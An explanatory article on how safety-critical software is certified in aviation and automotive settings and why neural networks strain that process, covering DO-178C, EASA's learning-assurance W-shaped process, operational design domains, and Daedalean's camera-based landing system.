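# Learning assurance and process-based certification of machine learning in aircraft and cars

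## How safety-critical software is certified, and why a neural network does not fit

Certification is the process in which an authority, or a manufacturer working under its rules, establishes that an aircraft, a car or a part of either is safe enough to use. For software, the evidence has traditionally come from inspection. Engineers write down what the program must do, design it, code it, and show reviewers that each step follows from the one before. Machine learning does not fit this process because nobody writes the logic of a neural network. Engineers choose its structure, collect examples and run a training algorithm, which adjusts thousands or millions of numbers (the weights) until the outputs match the examples well enough. A part of a system that gets its behavior from training on data, rather than from a programmer, is called a learned component.

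Since 2020, when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first artificial intelligence roadmap, regulators and standards committees have been working out what evidence could replace readable logic. Much of that evidence concerns how engineers built the component: where the data came from, how they checked it, and how they trained and tested the model. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned actions that give confidence in this process. Learning assurance is needed because the older certification method, which still governs written programs, was designed for them.

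### From a hazard to a line of code

Aviation authorities certify complete aircraft and engines, not software by itself, because experience has shown that many dangerous situations arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). Certification therefore starts with what could go wrong with the aircraft, such as a fire in the cargo hold. An automatic system that detects and puts out fires reduces that hazard, but engineers must then consider how the system itself could fail and what new hazards it introduces. Even a simple program that reads a smoke sensor and a temperature sensor and raises an alarm in the cockpit could miss a fire, or report one that does not exist and cause the crew to make an unnecessary emergency landing.

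American and European regulations grade failures by their worst effect. Catastrophic failure conditions, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable", which advisory material from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines as about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Rushby derives this figure from the life of a fleet. If an aircraft type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, it has a hundred such failures in total. For none of them to happen in the life of the fleet, each needs a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower.

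Software receives an assurance level, a grade of rigor based on the worst effect its failure could have. DO-178C sets out the work for each level. RTCA, an American standards organization, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011 as an update of DO-178B, from 1992. It is a means of compliance, a method that an authority accepts as showing conformity with a rule. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses it should satisfy every objective for the level in question. An objective states what the developers must achieve and largely leaves the choice of activities to them. The objective counts below come from Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools. A fifth level, E, is for software with no effect on safety and has no objectives.

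| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | may exceed 10⁻⁵ | 26 |

Suppose the safety assessment places the fire detector at Level A. After writing their plans, the developers turn the system requirement (warn the crew of a fire in time to act) into high-level requirements for the software. One might be to raise the alarm if the smoke reading exceeds a set limit or the temperature is rising faster than a set rate, provided that the sensors have passed their self-test. From these requirements the developers derive an architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further questions. They then write the source code and build the executable program. At each stage, reviewers check that the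 new item complies with the one it was derived from, that it is accurate and consistent, and that the links between the two are complete.

The standard's term for these links is traceability, and they run both ways. A reviewer can start from the smoke limit in the requirements and find the line of code that compares the reading with it, along with the tests that exercise that line. The reviewer can also start from the line and find the requirement that justifies it. If code has no requirement, either the code is a mistake or somebody forgot to write the requirement down.

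The developers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the extent to which those tests exercise the code's structure. Level C requires tests that reach every statement, and Level B also requires tests that drive every decision to both outcomes. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough to do this for the alarm rule, which has three conditions.

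| Test | Smoke above limit | Temperature climbing | Self-test passed | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the smoke reading, tests 2 and 3 only in the temperature, and tests 1 and 4 only in the self-test, and the alarm changes each time. Rushby sees three purposes in the criterion. The obvious one is thorough testing. The second is to make the requirements branch in about as much detail as the code, since the tests must come from the requirements and yet cover the code. The third is to reveal code that no such test can reach, which someone must then explain or remove.

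Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone outside the development team must do the checking, and the share of such objectives grows with the level. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, including MC/DC, but it requires independence for considerably more. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* classes 43 of the 71 objectives as verification. In the United States, engineers employed by the manufacturers and approved by the FAA do much of the oversight, reviewing the project at set stages.

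Carmakers follow a similar approach under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation occurs and how well the people involved could control the hazard. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the order in aviation. Higher levels come with stronger recommendations on design, review, testing, coverage and independent confirmation.

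### Process, design and product

A finished project leaves three kinds of evidence. Process evidence consists of records showing that development followed a defined method, with the required reviews and checks. For the fire detector, these include the signed review of the alarm rule and the log that ties each version of the code to its test results. Design evidence is an inspectable account of why the component computes what it computes. For the fire detector, this is the chain from "exceeds a set limit" to the comparison in the code, and anyone who doubts the alarm rule can read it and object. Product evidence consists of measurements or proofs about the finished component, such as trials with real smoke in a real hold. Rushby, like many others, distinguishes only process from product, but design evidence needs its own category because it is the kind a neural network lacks.

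A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. With a standard such as DO-178C, the committee that wrote the standard presumably worked out this argument in its meetings, and the applicant supplies only the evidence. Rushby finds merit in both approaches. A standard preserves a community's experience and sets a solid minimum, but it changes slowly and may be excessive in one place and too lax in another without anyone noticing. A safety case can fit its system exactly, but its quality depends on the people who write and review it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review judged its safety case worthless. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, is nonetheless based on the safety case.

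### The limit of testing

Running the finished component for a long time and counting its failures would be simpler than the paperwork, but this works for modest reliability targets and not for the highest ones.

If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). A failure-free run of n hours rules out a rate, at 95% confidence, if a component with that rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing. The boundary is where e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Zero failures in n hours therefore show only that the rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

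A company needs 300,000 failure-free hours to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the figure for a major failure condition. Fifty test rigs running day and night would complete those hours in 250 days. To support 10⁻⁹ per hour, the company needs three billion hours, or some 340,000 years on a single rig. The rule also applies when failures are counted per occasion instead of per hour. If the detector catches all of 3,000 test fires, the result supports a claim that it misses no more than one fire in a thousand.

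Two 1993 papers made this point central to the debate on software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, then engineers at NASA, calculated the average wait for the first failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take 1,141,550 years, and testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts from a prior belief and updates it on the data. An observer who begins in complete ignorance and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also pass without one. Someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a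 thousand must therefore believe almost from the start that the system is that reliable.

Testing is harder in practice than the formula suggests. The tests have to resemble real operation, and any repair to the software casts doubt on the hours already accumulated, since it may have introduced a new fault. Cheap computing has helped somewhat by letting engineers run enormous numbers of simulated hours. But this leaves doubt about whether the simulator is accurate and whether the software's answers are being judged correctly, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

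Redundancy does not solve the problem, because its calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If three teams write the detector separately, a vote decides, and each version fails independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion inputs. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can verify this independence without testing for as long as before. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, probably in part because some inputs are hard for everyone.

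### Does a rigorous process make reliable software?

Testing can only demonstrate failure rates several orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the rest of the confidence in Level A software must come from process and design. Whether they can provide it was disputed long before anyone proposed to fly a neural network. The committees that wrote DO-178 declined to state failure probabilities for software because they did not have enough confidence in the available estimates. This left what Rushby calls a conundrum, which is why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. The tolerable failure rate falls from Level D to Level A, but the objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels simply have more of them.

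DO-178C does not state its safety argument explicitly. Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct it in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA. For Level D they found two main claims: the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements, and the executable program satisfies the high-level requirements. A group of objectives supports each claim. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in the standard or its companion volume of why those objectives suffice, so they had to simply assert that the objectives are sufficient.

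Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that authorities required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted a method that could not demonstrate it either. They also calculated how much confidence a method's good record justifies. If a development method has produced n satisfactory products out of n, and nothing was known about it beforehand, the probability that the next product will be satisfactory is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product will be unsatisfactory. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the new product is comparable to the old ones, and no one has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Academies likewise concluded that developers should state explicitly what they claim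 for a system and support those claims with evidence about that system, and that compliance with a prescribed process is no substitute.

The best defense of the established practice changes what the process is supposed to prove. Following earlier work by Littlewood and others, Rushby proposes that rigorous development gives no direct information about a failure rate. It raises the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. The chance of a failure is then at most

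P(imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect).

Nuclear regulators take the probability that software is imperfect to be 1, and test until the probability that imperfect software fails is below about 10⁻³. Aircraft certification instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, and relies entirely on the development process to make imperfection unlikely. This explains why checking for correctness should increase with the severity of a failure, but it does not establish how unlikely the process makes imperfection. Rushby estimates from incidents in service that recent flight software fails at something like 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Extensive testing of complete systems, for which developers claim no credit, may well push the probability that imperfect software fails below 10⁻³. On those figures, software developed to Level A would have a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴,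 far higher than one in a billion.

Returning to the subject after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini also treat good practice as evidence of possible perfection, and they complain that the industry has collected little hard evidence on which practices work. They disagree with people who had cited their 1993 argument in defense of DO-178B, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, certification without the demonstration must be right. In their view, there may simply be limited grounds for confidence before a system enters service.

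The FAA has since backed the Overarching Properties, an attempt to state the purpose of all the objectives as three properties. Intent means that the defined behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior. Correctness means that the implementation matches the defined behavior under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behavior does not require has no unacceptable effect. An applicant could argue directly that a system has these properties, whatever technology it uses. For the fire detector, intent covers the choice of smoke limit, correctness covers the code that applies it, and innocuity covers anything else the program might do, such as silence the alarm in an old test mode. The properties structure the argument, but somebody must still judge whether it is good enough.

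Aircraft software has a good safety record, which defenders of DO-178 can cite, but the record does not show that DO-178 is the cause. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error, although there had been one accident with serious injuries and several incidents. Enhanced ground proximity warning software had also largely ended the accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into terrain, once responsible for half of all aviation deaths. Rushby's count predates the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acted on false sensor readings and pushed the nose down. The good record also has other possible causes. The industry investigates every accident and learns from it. New airliners resemble old ones, and big changes come ten or twenty years apart. Few companies build the systems, most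 have long experience and a culture of safety, and the aircraft makers have traditionally watched their suppliers closely. Any of these might explain much of the record, and companies do not publish the data needed to separate their effects.

Essentially all the flight software failures that Rushby knew of came from improper requirements, and none from programming errors. The incident reports suggest that developers have become very good at building what the requirements describe, but are less good at specifying the right behavior. A learned component makes specifying that behavior harder.

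### What a neural network takes away

Suppose the manufacturer now replaces the alarm rule with a neural network that takes a camera image of the hold and returns a score for fire. A camera might detect a small flame before any smoke reached a sensor, and nobody could write rules for what every fire looks like among crates, nets and suitcases. The developers first define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the component has to work, including the type of hold, the camera, the range of lighting and how high the cargo may be stacked. They then collect images under those conditions, with and without fire, and train the network on them.

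A small image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values. In a first layer of 100 neurons, each neuron multiplies every pixel value by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. That layer alone has 409,600 weights. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes where a neural network departs from the established certification method.

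The mismatch starts with the requirements. "Raise the alarm if the image shows a fire" is a good system requirement, but no one can refine it step by step into something a programmer could code, which is why a network is trained instead. The network learns its detailed behavior from the training images, so a gap in them, such as no fires at night, does the same damage as a missing requirement in written software and is harder to spot.

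Traceability then fails at the weights. The code that multiplies and adds is ordinary software, and reviewers can trace it to the requirement to compute this particular network. But they cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. The only explanation for why one of the 409,600 weights is 0.031 and not 0.029 is that the training algorithm produced that value. On its own, the value has no meaning that an engineer could check.

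Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but full coverage is no longer evidence of thorough testing. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, because every neuron takes part, to some degree, in processing every image. In the fire detector, one loop serves all the neurons, and its only decision is whether a sum is positive. An image that makes some sums positive and others negative takes that decision both ways. Two images, one above the alarm score and one below it, would also cover the final comparison and so meet the coverage criterion for Level A. MC/DC then serves none of the purposes that Rushby found in it. It does not ensure thorough testing, and it does not require more detailed requirements, since the code has hardly any branches for them to match. An unintended function would not show up as unreachable code either. If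 the network had learned to treat orange cargo nets as flames, that behaviour would be spread over weights that every image uses.

Developers must also show that the network performs acceptably on images unlike those in its training set, and look for odd behavior in rare conditions. With the written rule, a reviewer could at least work out the answer for any pair of sensor readings. Developers must also convert the network to run on an aircraft's hardware, which is more limited than the computers used for training, and the conversion can introduce small discrepancies.

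So the developers of the learned detector can offer process evidence and product evidence, but very little design evidence. The 3/n rule applies equally to conventional software. A conventional Level A program also falls far short of three billion test hours, but its reviewers can read its logic.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) is a "Statement of Concerns" that EUROCAE also issued as ER-022. It reviews the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems against a typical machine-learning development, and outlines what a new standard would have to provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it found the traditional methods insufficient on their own. Those methods still apply to the code and hardware that run the network, but they do not cover the data and the training. To cover these, EASA has added a second development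 cycle to the usual one, in a sequence it calls W-shaped.

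## EASA's learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA developed the W-shaped process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software for civil aircraft. In a joint project from July 2019 to March 2020, they studied how an authority might come to trust a neural network that helps a pilot land, and published a 104-page extract of their findings. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports its results. The first project dealt mostly with data and with performance on new inputs. The second also covered how to move a network from the training computers to the aircraft and what explanations it should come with, and examined its place in a safety assessment in more detail.

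EASA built on this work in a series of concept papers that describe the objectives it expects to set, well before they appear in any rule. It opened the first draft for comment in April 2021. The draft's central proposal was to shift assurance toward the data and the learning itself (Aviation Today, 2021). The finished version, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, followed in December 2021 and covered only systems that assist a human. Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, came out in March 2024. It adds systems that choose and carry out actions under a human's full oversight, and a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels.

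EASA's aim became more modest. Its 2021 draft described the main challenge as providing "guarantees" that a model would perform adequately on unseen data. By 2024 it wanted "an adequate level of confidence", which is probably closer to what is achievable.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new material covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit rules and facts. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human may be at a distance or absent. Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper that EASA planned under its current roadmap. Issue 02 remains the latest finished version, and the numbered objectives below come from it.

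### What the definition covers

EASA defines learning assurance as the "planned and systematic actions used to substantiate, at an adequate level of confidence" that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. Developers must correct enough errors that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalizes sufficiently, and is robust.

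The definition therefore covers both the process and the product. An applicant needs complete records, including evidence of where the data came from, and a network that performs well in tests.

The phrase "specified level of performance" reflects a difference from written software. A wrong answer from a written program for even one pair of sensor readings is an error that the developers must fix, but a network that misreads one image in a thousand may still meet its requirements. In learning assurance, the errors that matter are mistakes in how the network was developed, such as wrong labels, conditions missing from the data, or test images that slipped into the training set.

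EASA applies all this to an "AI/ML constituent", its term for a bounded group of hardware and software items that includes at least one trained model. For the cargo-hold fire detector, the constituent would contain the network, the code that prepares each camera image, and the code that compares the network's score with the alarm limit.

### Requirements and data

Engineers usually draw system development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and verification up the right. The W joins two Vs. In the first, developers train and test a model. In the second, they turn the model into software on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. Existing methods still cover the requirements at both ends of the W, and the conventional parts of the system go through their own V at the same time. Developers can also return to earlier steps, for instance to collect more data after a poor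 test result.

The applicant, the company seeking approval, first describes who will use the system and the conditions in which the whole system must work. EASA calls these conditions the operational domain. Under objective DA-03, the applicant refines them into the ODD of the constituent. For the fire detector, some parameters carry over, such as the type of hold. Others matter only because the detector uses a camera, such as contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. A range may also be narrower than in the operational domain if the network would not meet its requirements across the full range.

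The applicant also writes requirements for safety, security and function (DA-02), including detecting inputs unlike those the network learned from. Further requirements (DA-04) cover the data's origin, accuracy and resolution, how people label the data, and how independent the data sets must be of each other.

At this point a reviewer has written requirements to read, much as with ordinary software. Under DA-07, experts in the system and in the constituent check whether the ODD's parameters and ranges are correct and complete. They have only their knowledge of cargo holds to help them notice a missing parameter. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), points out that EASA specifies certain properties of ODDs but gives developers no guidance on format or method. This matters because the ODD governs nearly everything that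 follows, starting with the choice of data.

In the data management step, the applicant collects images that fit the ODD, labels and cleans them, and divides them into three sets. Developers use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate models, and keep the test set for verification. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the other two, and ideally to come from real operation.

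Most of the work in the data management step comes from objective DM-07, which asks the applicant to verify the data throughout the step. EASA suggests examining five qualities of the data, of which completeness and representativeness are the hardest to establish.

To assess the data's completeness, the applicant can divide the ODD into cells and count the images in each. If the fire detector's ODD has three types of hold, ten bands of brightness, five of stacking height and four of blur, it has 600 cells, and an applicant with 60,000 images can list how many fall into each. A reviewer can repeat the count and ask about the empty cells. The method works less well as the number of parameters grows. Ten parameters with five bands each make almost ten million cells (5¹⁰ = 9,765,625), most of which will stay empty.

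Representativeness means that the data follow the right distribution and that developers sampled them independently. Standard statistical tests can compare, for example, the spread of brightness in the images with the spread expected in service. Representativeness and completeness conflict for rare events. Cargo fires almost never happen, so a data set that mirrored normal service would contain hardly any, while a complete set needs many fires in every type of hold. The applicant has to choose a distribution and justify it.

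EASA admits that simple parameters may also describe an image too shallowly, because nobody can codify every possible background. One alternative, from the first Daedalean project, is a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that the set belongs to the intended distribution. The applicant has to show that this probability is high for sets that belong and low for sets that do not. EASA also funded a two-year research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find methods and tools for such questions. From its early results, EASA concluded that engineers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgment.

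The other three qualities are easier to audit. For accuracy, the applicant looks for errors introduced by sensors, data cleaning and labeling. For independence, a reviewer can check whether any image appears in two sets. For traceability, the applicant must be able to follow each data set back to its source through every intermediate step, and to repeat each operation. A reviewer who doubts a label can therefore check the original image, although nobody can trace which weights that image changed.

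### Training and testing the model

Under LM-02, the applicant documents how it will train the network and what results it expects before training starts. This covers the model family, the learning algorithm, the initial weights, acceptable levels of robustness, and the expected performance on each of the three data sets. It also covers the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces, and its link to the performance that matters in service. A loss function that penalizes a missed fire no more than a false alarm could produce a network that does well on average but still misses fires.

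The timing of these records matters to a reviewer because, if the developers set the target before they had the result, they cannot have adjusted it to fit. EASA also wants the data sets and the tools that transformed them under configuration management, so that the applicant can show which version of each it used for the final model.

This preparation also includes objectives LM-03 and LM-04. Under LM-03, the applicant states how far it relies on the training environment and qualifies that environment accordingly. Under LM-04, it provides generalization bounds, which are statistical limits on how much worse the model may perform in service than in development.

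The developers then train the network, check it on the validation set, change the settings and train again until it performs well enough. LM-05 requires them to document the result, including curves that show how the error fell during training. A reviewer can use these curves to spot a network that is memorizing its examples instead of learning what fires look like, because its error keeps falling on the training images while it rises on the validation images. Developers must also record any later change to the model that may affect its behavior, such as removing weak connections (LM-06), and provide evidence that they can reproduce the training (LM-07).

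The applicant next verifies the learning process using the test set. It measures the model's performance (LM-09), passes the figures to the safety assessment, and tests the model against its requirements (LM-10). It retrains the network with altered data or different starting weights to check whether the training method is stable (LM-11). It then disturbs the inputs, for example with sensor noise, and checks that the output stays stable across the whole ODD (LM-12). For robustness (LM-13), the test cases include rare combinations of conditions, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and inputs an adversary might design to mislead the network.

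This is product evidence, and a reviewer can judge it without knowing how the network works. Its main weakness is that the test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If twenty candidate networks each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A skeptical reviewer would therefore ask how many times the developers had used the test set. Cima and colleagues want developers to control repeated evaluations on it carefully, and EASA warns that returning to an earlier step may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one.

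### From the trained model to the aircraft

In the implementation step, developers remove information needed only for training, such as the gradients used to adjust the weights. They also turn the weights into constants and convert the model into a format that the aircraft's computer can run. Under IMP-04, they identify each transformation and confirm its effect on the model's behavior. They set requirements for memory, maximum calculation time, and how far the outputs may differ from those of the trained model.

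The resulting version is called the inference model. Once its description is fixed, engineers can develop the software and hardware that run it by established methods, including DO-178C. EASA expects these methods to need some additions. It also has no adequate guidance yet for graphics processors, whose internal timing is hard to predict.

To verify the inference model, the applicant then repeats much of the earlier testing. It reruns the test set (IMP-08), rechecks stability and robustness, and shows that the conversion did not harm the properties established before (IMP-06). Finally, it tests the whole constituent on the target hardware, connected to representative interfaces and real sensors (IMP-11). For most of these checks, the reviewer can compare results from the training computers with those from the aircraft's computer, using tolerances that the applicant set in advance.

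The last step before the ordinary verification of requirements is what Cima and colleagues call independent data and learning verification, which EASA also calls "verification of verification". Under DM-08, the applicant returns to the data once the component is finished, reassesses the ODD, confirms that the data sets met their requirements, and checks that the test set covers the whole ODD. Under LM-16, it confirms that the tests of the trained model are complete, including performance for every pair of ODD parameters.

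EASA wants this step to support confidence that the component has no unintended behavior. Structural coverage cannot give that confidence for a network, so the applicant measures coverage of the operating conditions instead. The requirement covers only pairs of parameters, which keeps the task manageable. Ten parameters with five bands each have 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, so the applicant needs results for 1,125 combinations rather than about ten million. Such testing would reveal a failure that depends on darkness and blur, but it could miss one that occurs only when the hold is dark, the image is blurred and the cargo reaches the ceiling.

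### Declared conditions in place of traceability

EASA accepts that traceability from requirement to code to test breaks down inside a neural network. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in a conference paper that a model's behavior "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

In Proposed Issue 03, EASA calls the operational domain and the ODD a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters. EASA reasons that nobody can verify every behavior of a learned component because too many inputs are possible, so it tries to keep the uncertainty within stated limits.

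The proxy instead links a system requirement to a parameter of the ODD, that parameter to a set of images, and those images to test results. In service, a monitor can compare each new image with the declared ranges. Someone who asks why the fire detector raised an alarm can learn that the hold was within the conditions for which the applicant had collected data and measured performance, but won't get a rule that explains the alarm.

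This chain has a gap when a scene meets every declared condition but differs from everything in the data. Suppose a shipper covers a pallet of medicines with a reflective thermal blanket. In the camera image, a lamp's reflection in the blanket looks like a flickering orange patch, and the network reports a fire. The hold, camera, brightness and stacking height are all within the ODD, but the developers collected their images from flights that carried no such blankets.

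| Check | Result | Why the blanket escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of the ODD (DA-07) | Pass | No one thought of wrapping as a parameter |
| Completeness of the data (DM-07) | Pass | Every cell contains images, none with a blanket |
| Representativeness of the data (DM-07) | Pass | Brightness and contrast match those in service |
| Performance on the test set (LM-09) | Pass | The test images come from the same flights |
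| Monitoring of the ODD in service | In range | Each parameter has a permitted value |

Better sampling would be of limited help. If reflective blankets appear in one hold image in 10,000, even a perfectly random test set of 3,000 images has a 74% chance of containing none (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If the set contains one and the network gets it wrong, the measured error rate rises by only one in 3,000 and may still meet the requirement.

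EASA's process does provide chances to catch the problem. Robustness tests include inputs from outside the expected distribution, and a tester with air freight experience might think of blankets. A monitor that compares whole images with the training data, not only their brightness, might flag the scene as unfamiliar. The reassessment of the ODD under DM-08 might also catch it. But each of these depends on somebody's imagination or on a detector that can make mistakes.

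Traceability does not protect written software against a scene that its requirements overlooked either. But once someone raises the case of the blankets, a reviewer can read the smoke and temperature rule and work out what it would do. To find out what the network would do, the reviewer has to test it on a blanket, and the result holds only for that blanket in that light. The proxy is useful for showing where the evidence applies, but it cannot replace an explanation of why the component gives the answer it does.

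### Explanations, and what to do without them

Part of that account could come from explainability, which EASA treats as a property every safety-related AI system should have. It defines explainability as the capability to give humans "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at the right time. Cima and colleagues found that the term's meanings vary between groups in the field and sometimes conflict. EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience.

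Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who need detail on the inner workings to find errors, detect bias in the data and establish which features of an input cause which outputs. For the fire detector, a heat map could mark the parts of each image that contributed most to the score. If it kept marking orange cargo nets, the engineers would have found an unintended function.

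Operational explainability is for the people who use the system in flight or in a control tower. If a pilot gets a fire warning, a picture of the cargo hold with the suspicious area outlined might help them decide whether to divert, if it arrives in time, whereas a map of the neural network's activity would be no use to them.

Development explainability is the closest EASA's framework comes to design evidence, though it falls well short of a rule that engineers can read. A heat map shows where in the image the network responded, but engineers must still infer what it responded to. Explaining what the network did with a thousand images also does not establish what it will do with the next one.

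EASA expects that applicants will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to satisfy all its objectives on assurance and human factors. They may then have to deal with the remaining risk by other means, which EASA calls AI safety risk mitigation. If nobody can rule out an unexpected output by studying the network, something outside the network has to limit the harm. For example, the manufacturer of the fire detector could keep the old smoke and temperature rule running and allow the network to add an alarm but never to cancel one. If the network missed a fire, the crew would be no worse off than before, although they would still have to deal with the network's false alarms.

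EASA also limits where applicants may use learned components. Under Issue 02, it will at first accept supervised learning only in items below the two highest assurance levels, and unsupervised learning only at Level D, because it has too little operational experience and cannot yet name a means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. A manufacturer therefore could not replace the Level A fire detector with a network, however good its learning assurance was.

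### From concept paper to rule

The concept papers are not binding, but EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements that an authority writes when its existing rules do not cover a new design feature. One of them appears in the UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*. EASA justified it by saying that the specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or the assessment of ethical questions.

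EASA began formal rulemaking with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. Its legal basis lies partly in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic regulation on civil aviation so that lawmakers must take these requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components, but aircraft makers do not have to follow the section directly. EASA presents the proposal as its response to Article 108, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later extend to aviation domains the article does not name.

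The terms of reference make EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, Issue 02 the basis for this work, so the proposal covers assistance and human-AI teaming, with supervised and unsupervised learning. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI later. Proposed Issue 03 therefore has a broader scope than the draft rules.

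The proposal is a general framework that an applicant could not yet use to certify a particular aircraft system. A second proposal, which EASA scheduled for 2026, will connect the framework to the regulations for individual aviation domains. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

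## Daedalean's runway and traffic detectors: predicting performance on inputs the model has not seen

The two Daedalean products behind the W-shaped process, a runway detector and a detector of other aircraft, both use neural networks to interpret camera images. EASA therefore needed to know how a network would perform on images it had not been tested on. In a presentation of the runway project, EASA called a guarantee of generalization crucial to learning assurance. Statistical methods can provide such guarantees, but only under assumptions that images from a flying aircraft rarely satisfy.

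### The landing system and its flight tests

The runway detector is part of Daedalean's Visual Landing System, which the company also studied with the FAA from September 2020 to September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes a system for small private aircraft that land on hard runways in daylight and good visibility. It cites figures showing that 41% of accidents involving small non-commercial airplanes happen during landing. The system could also take over when satellite navigation fails or is jammed, because its only external sensor is a forward-facing camera.

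One neural network, together with a tracking program, searches the whole image for runways. Once the system has locked onto a runway, a second network extracts the runway's geometry from a close crop of the image. Conventional software then converts the geometry into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the estimates over time and calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path, much as a radio landing system would. A monitor checks for images unlike the networks' training data, and every output includes an uncertainty and a validity flag.

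The developers trained the system on real photographs and synthetic images of runways. They calculated how often it would fail to detect a runway and how long it would keep tracking one. They also blurred parts of the runway image to find out which parts the geometry network depended on.

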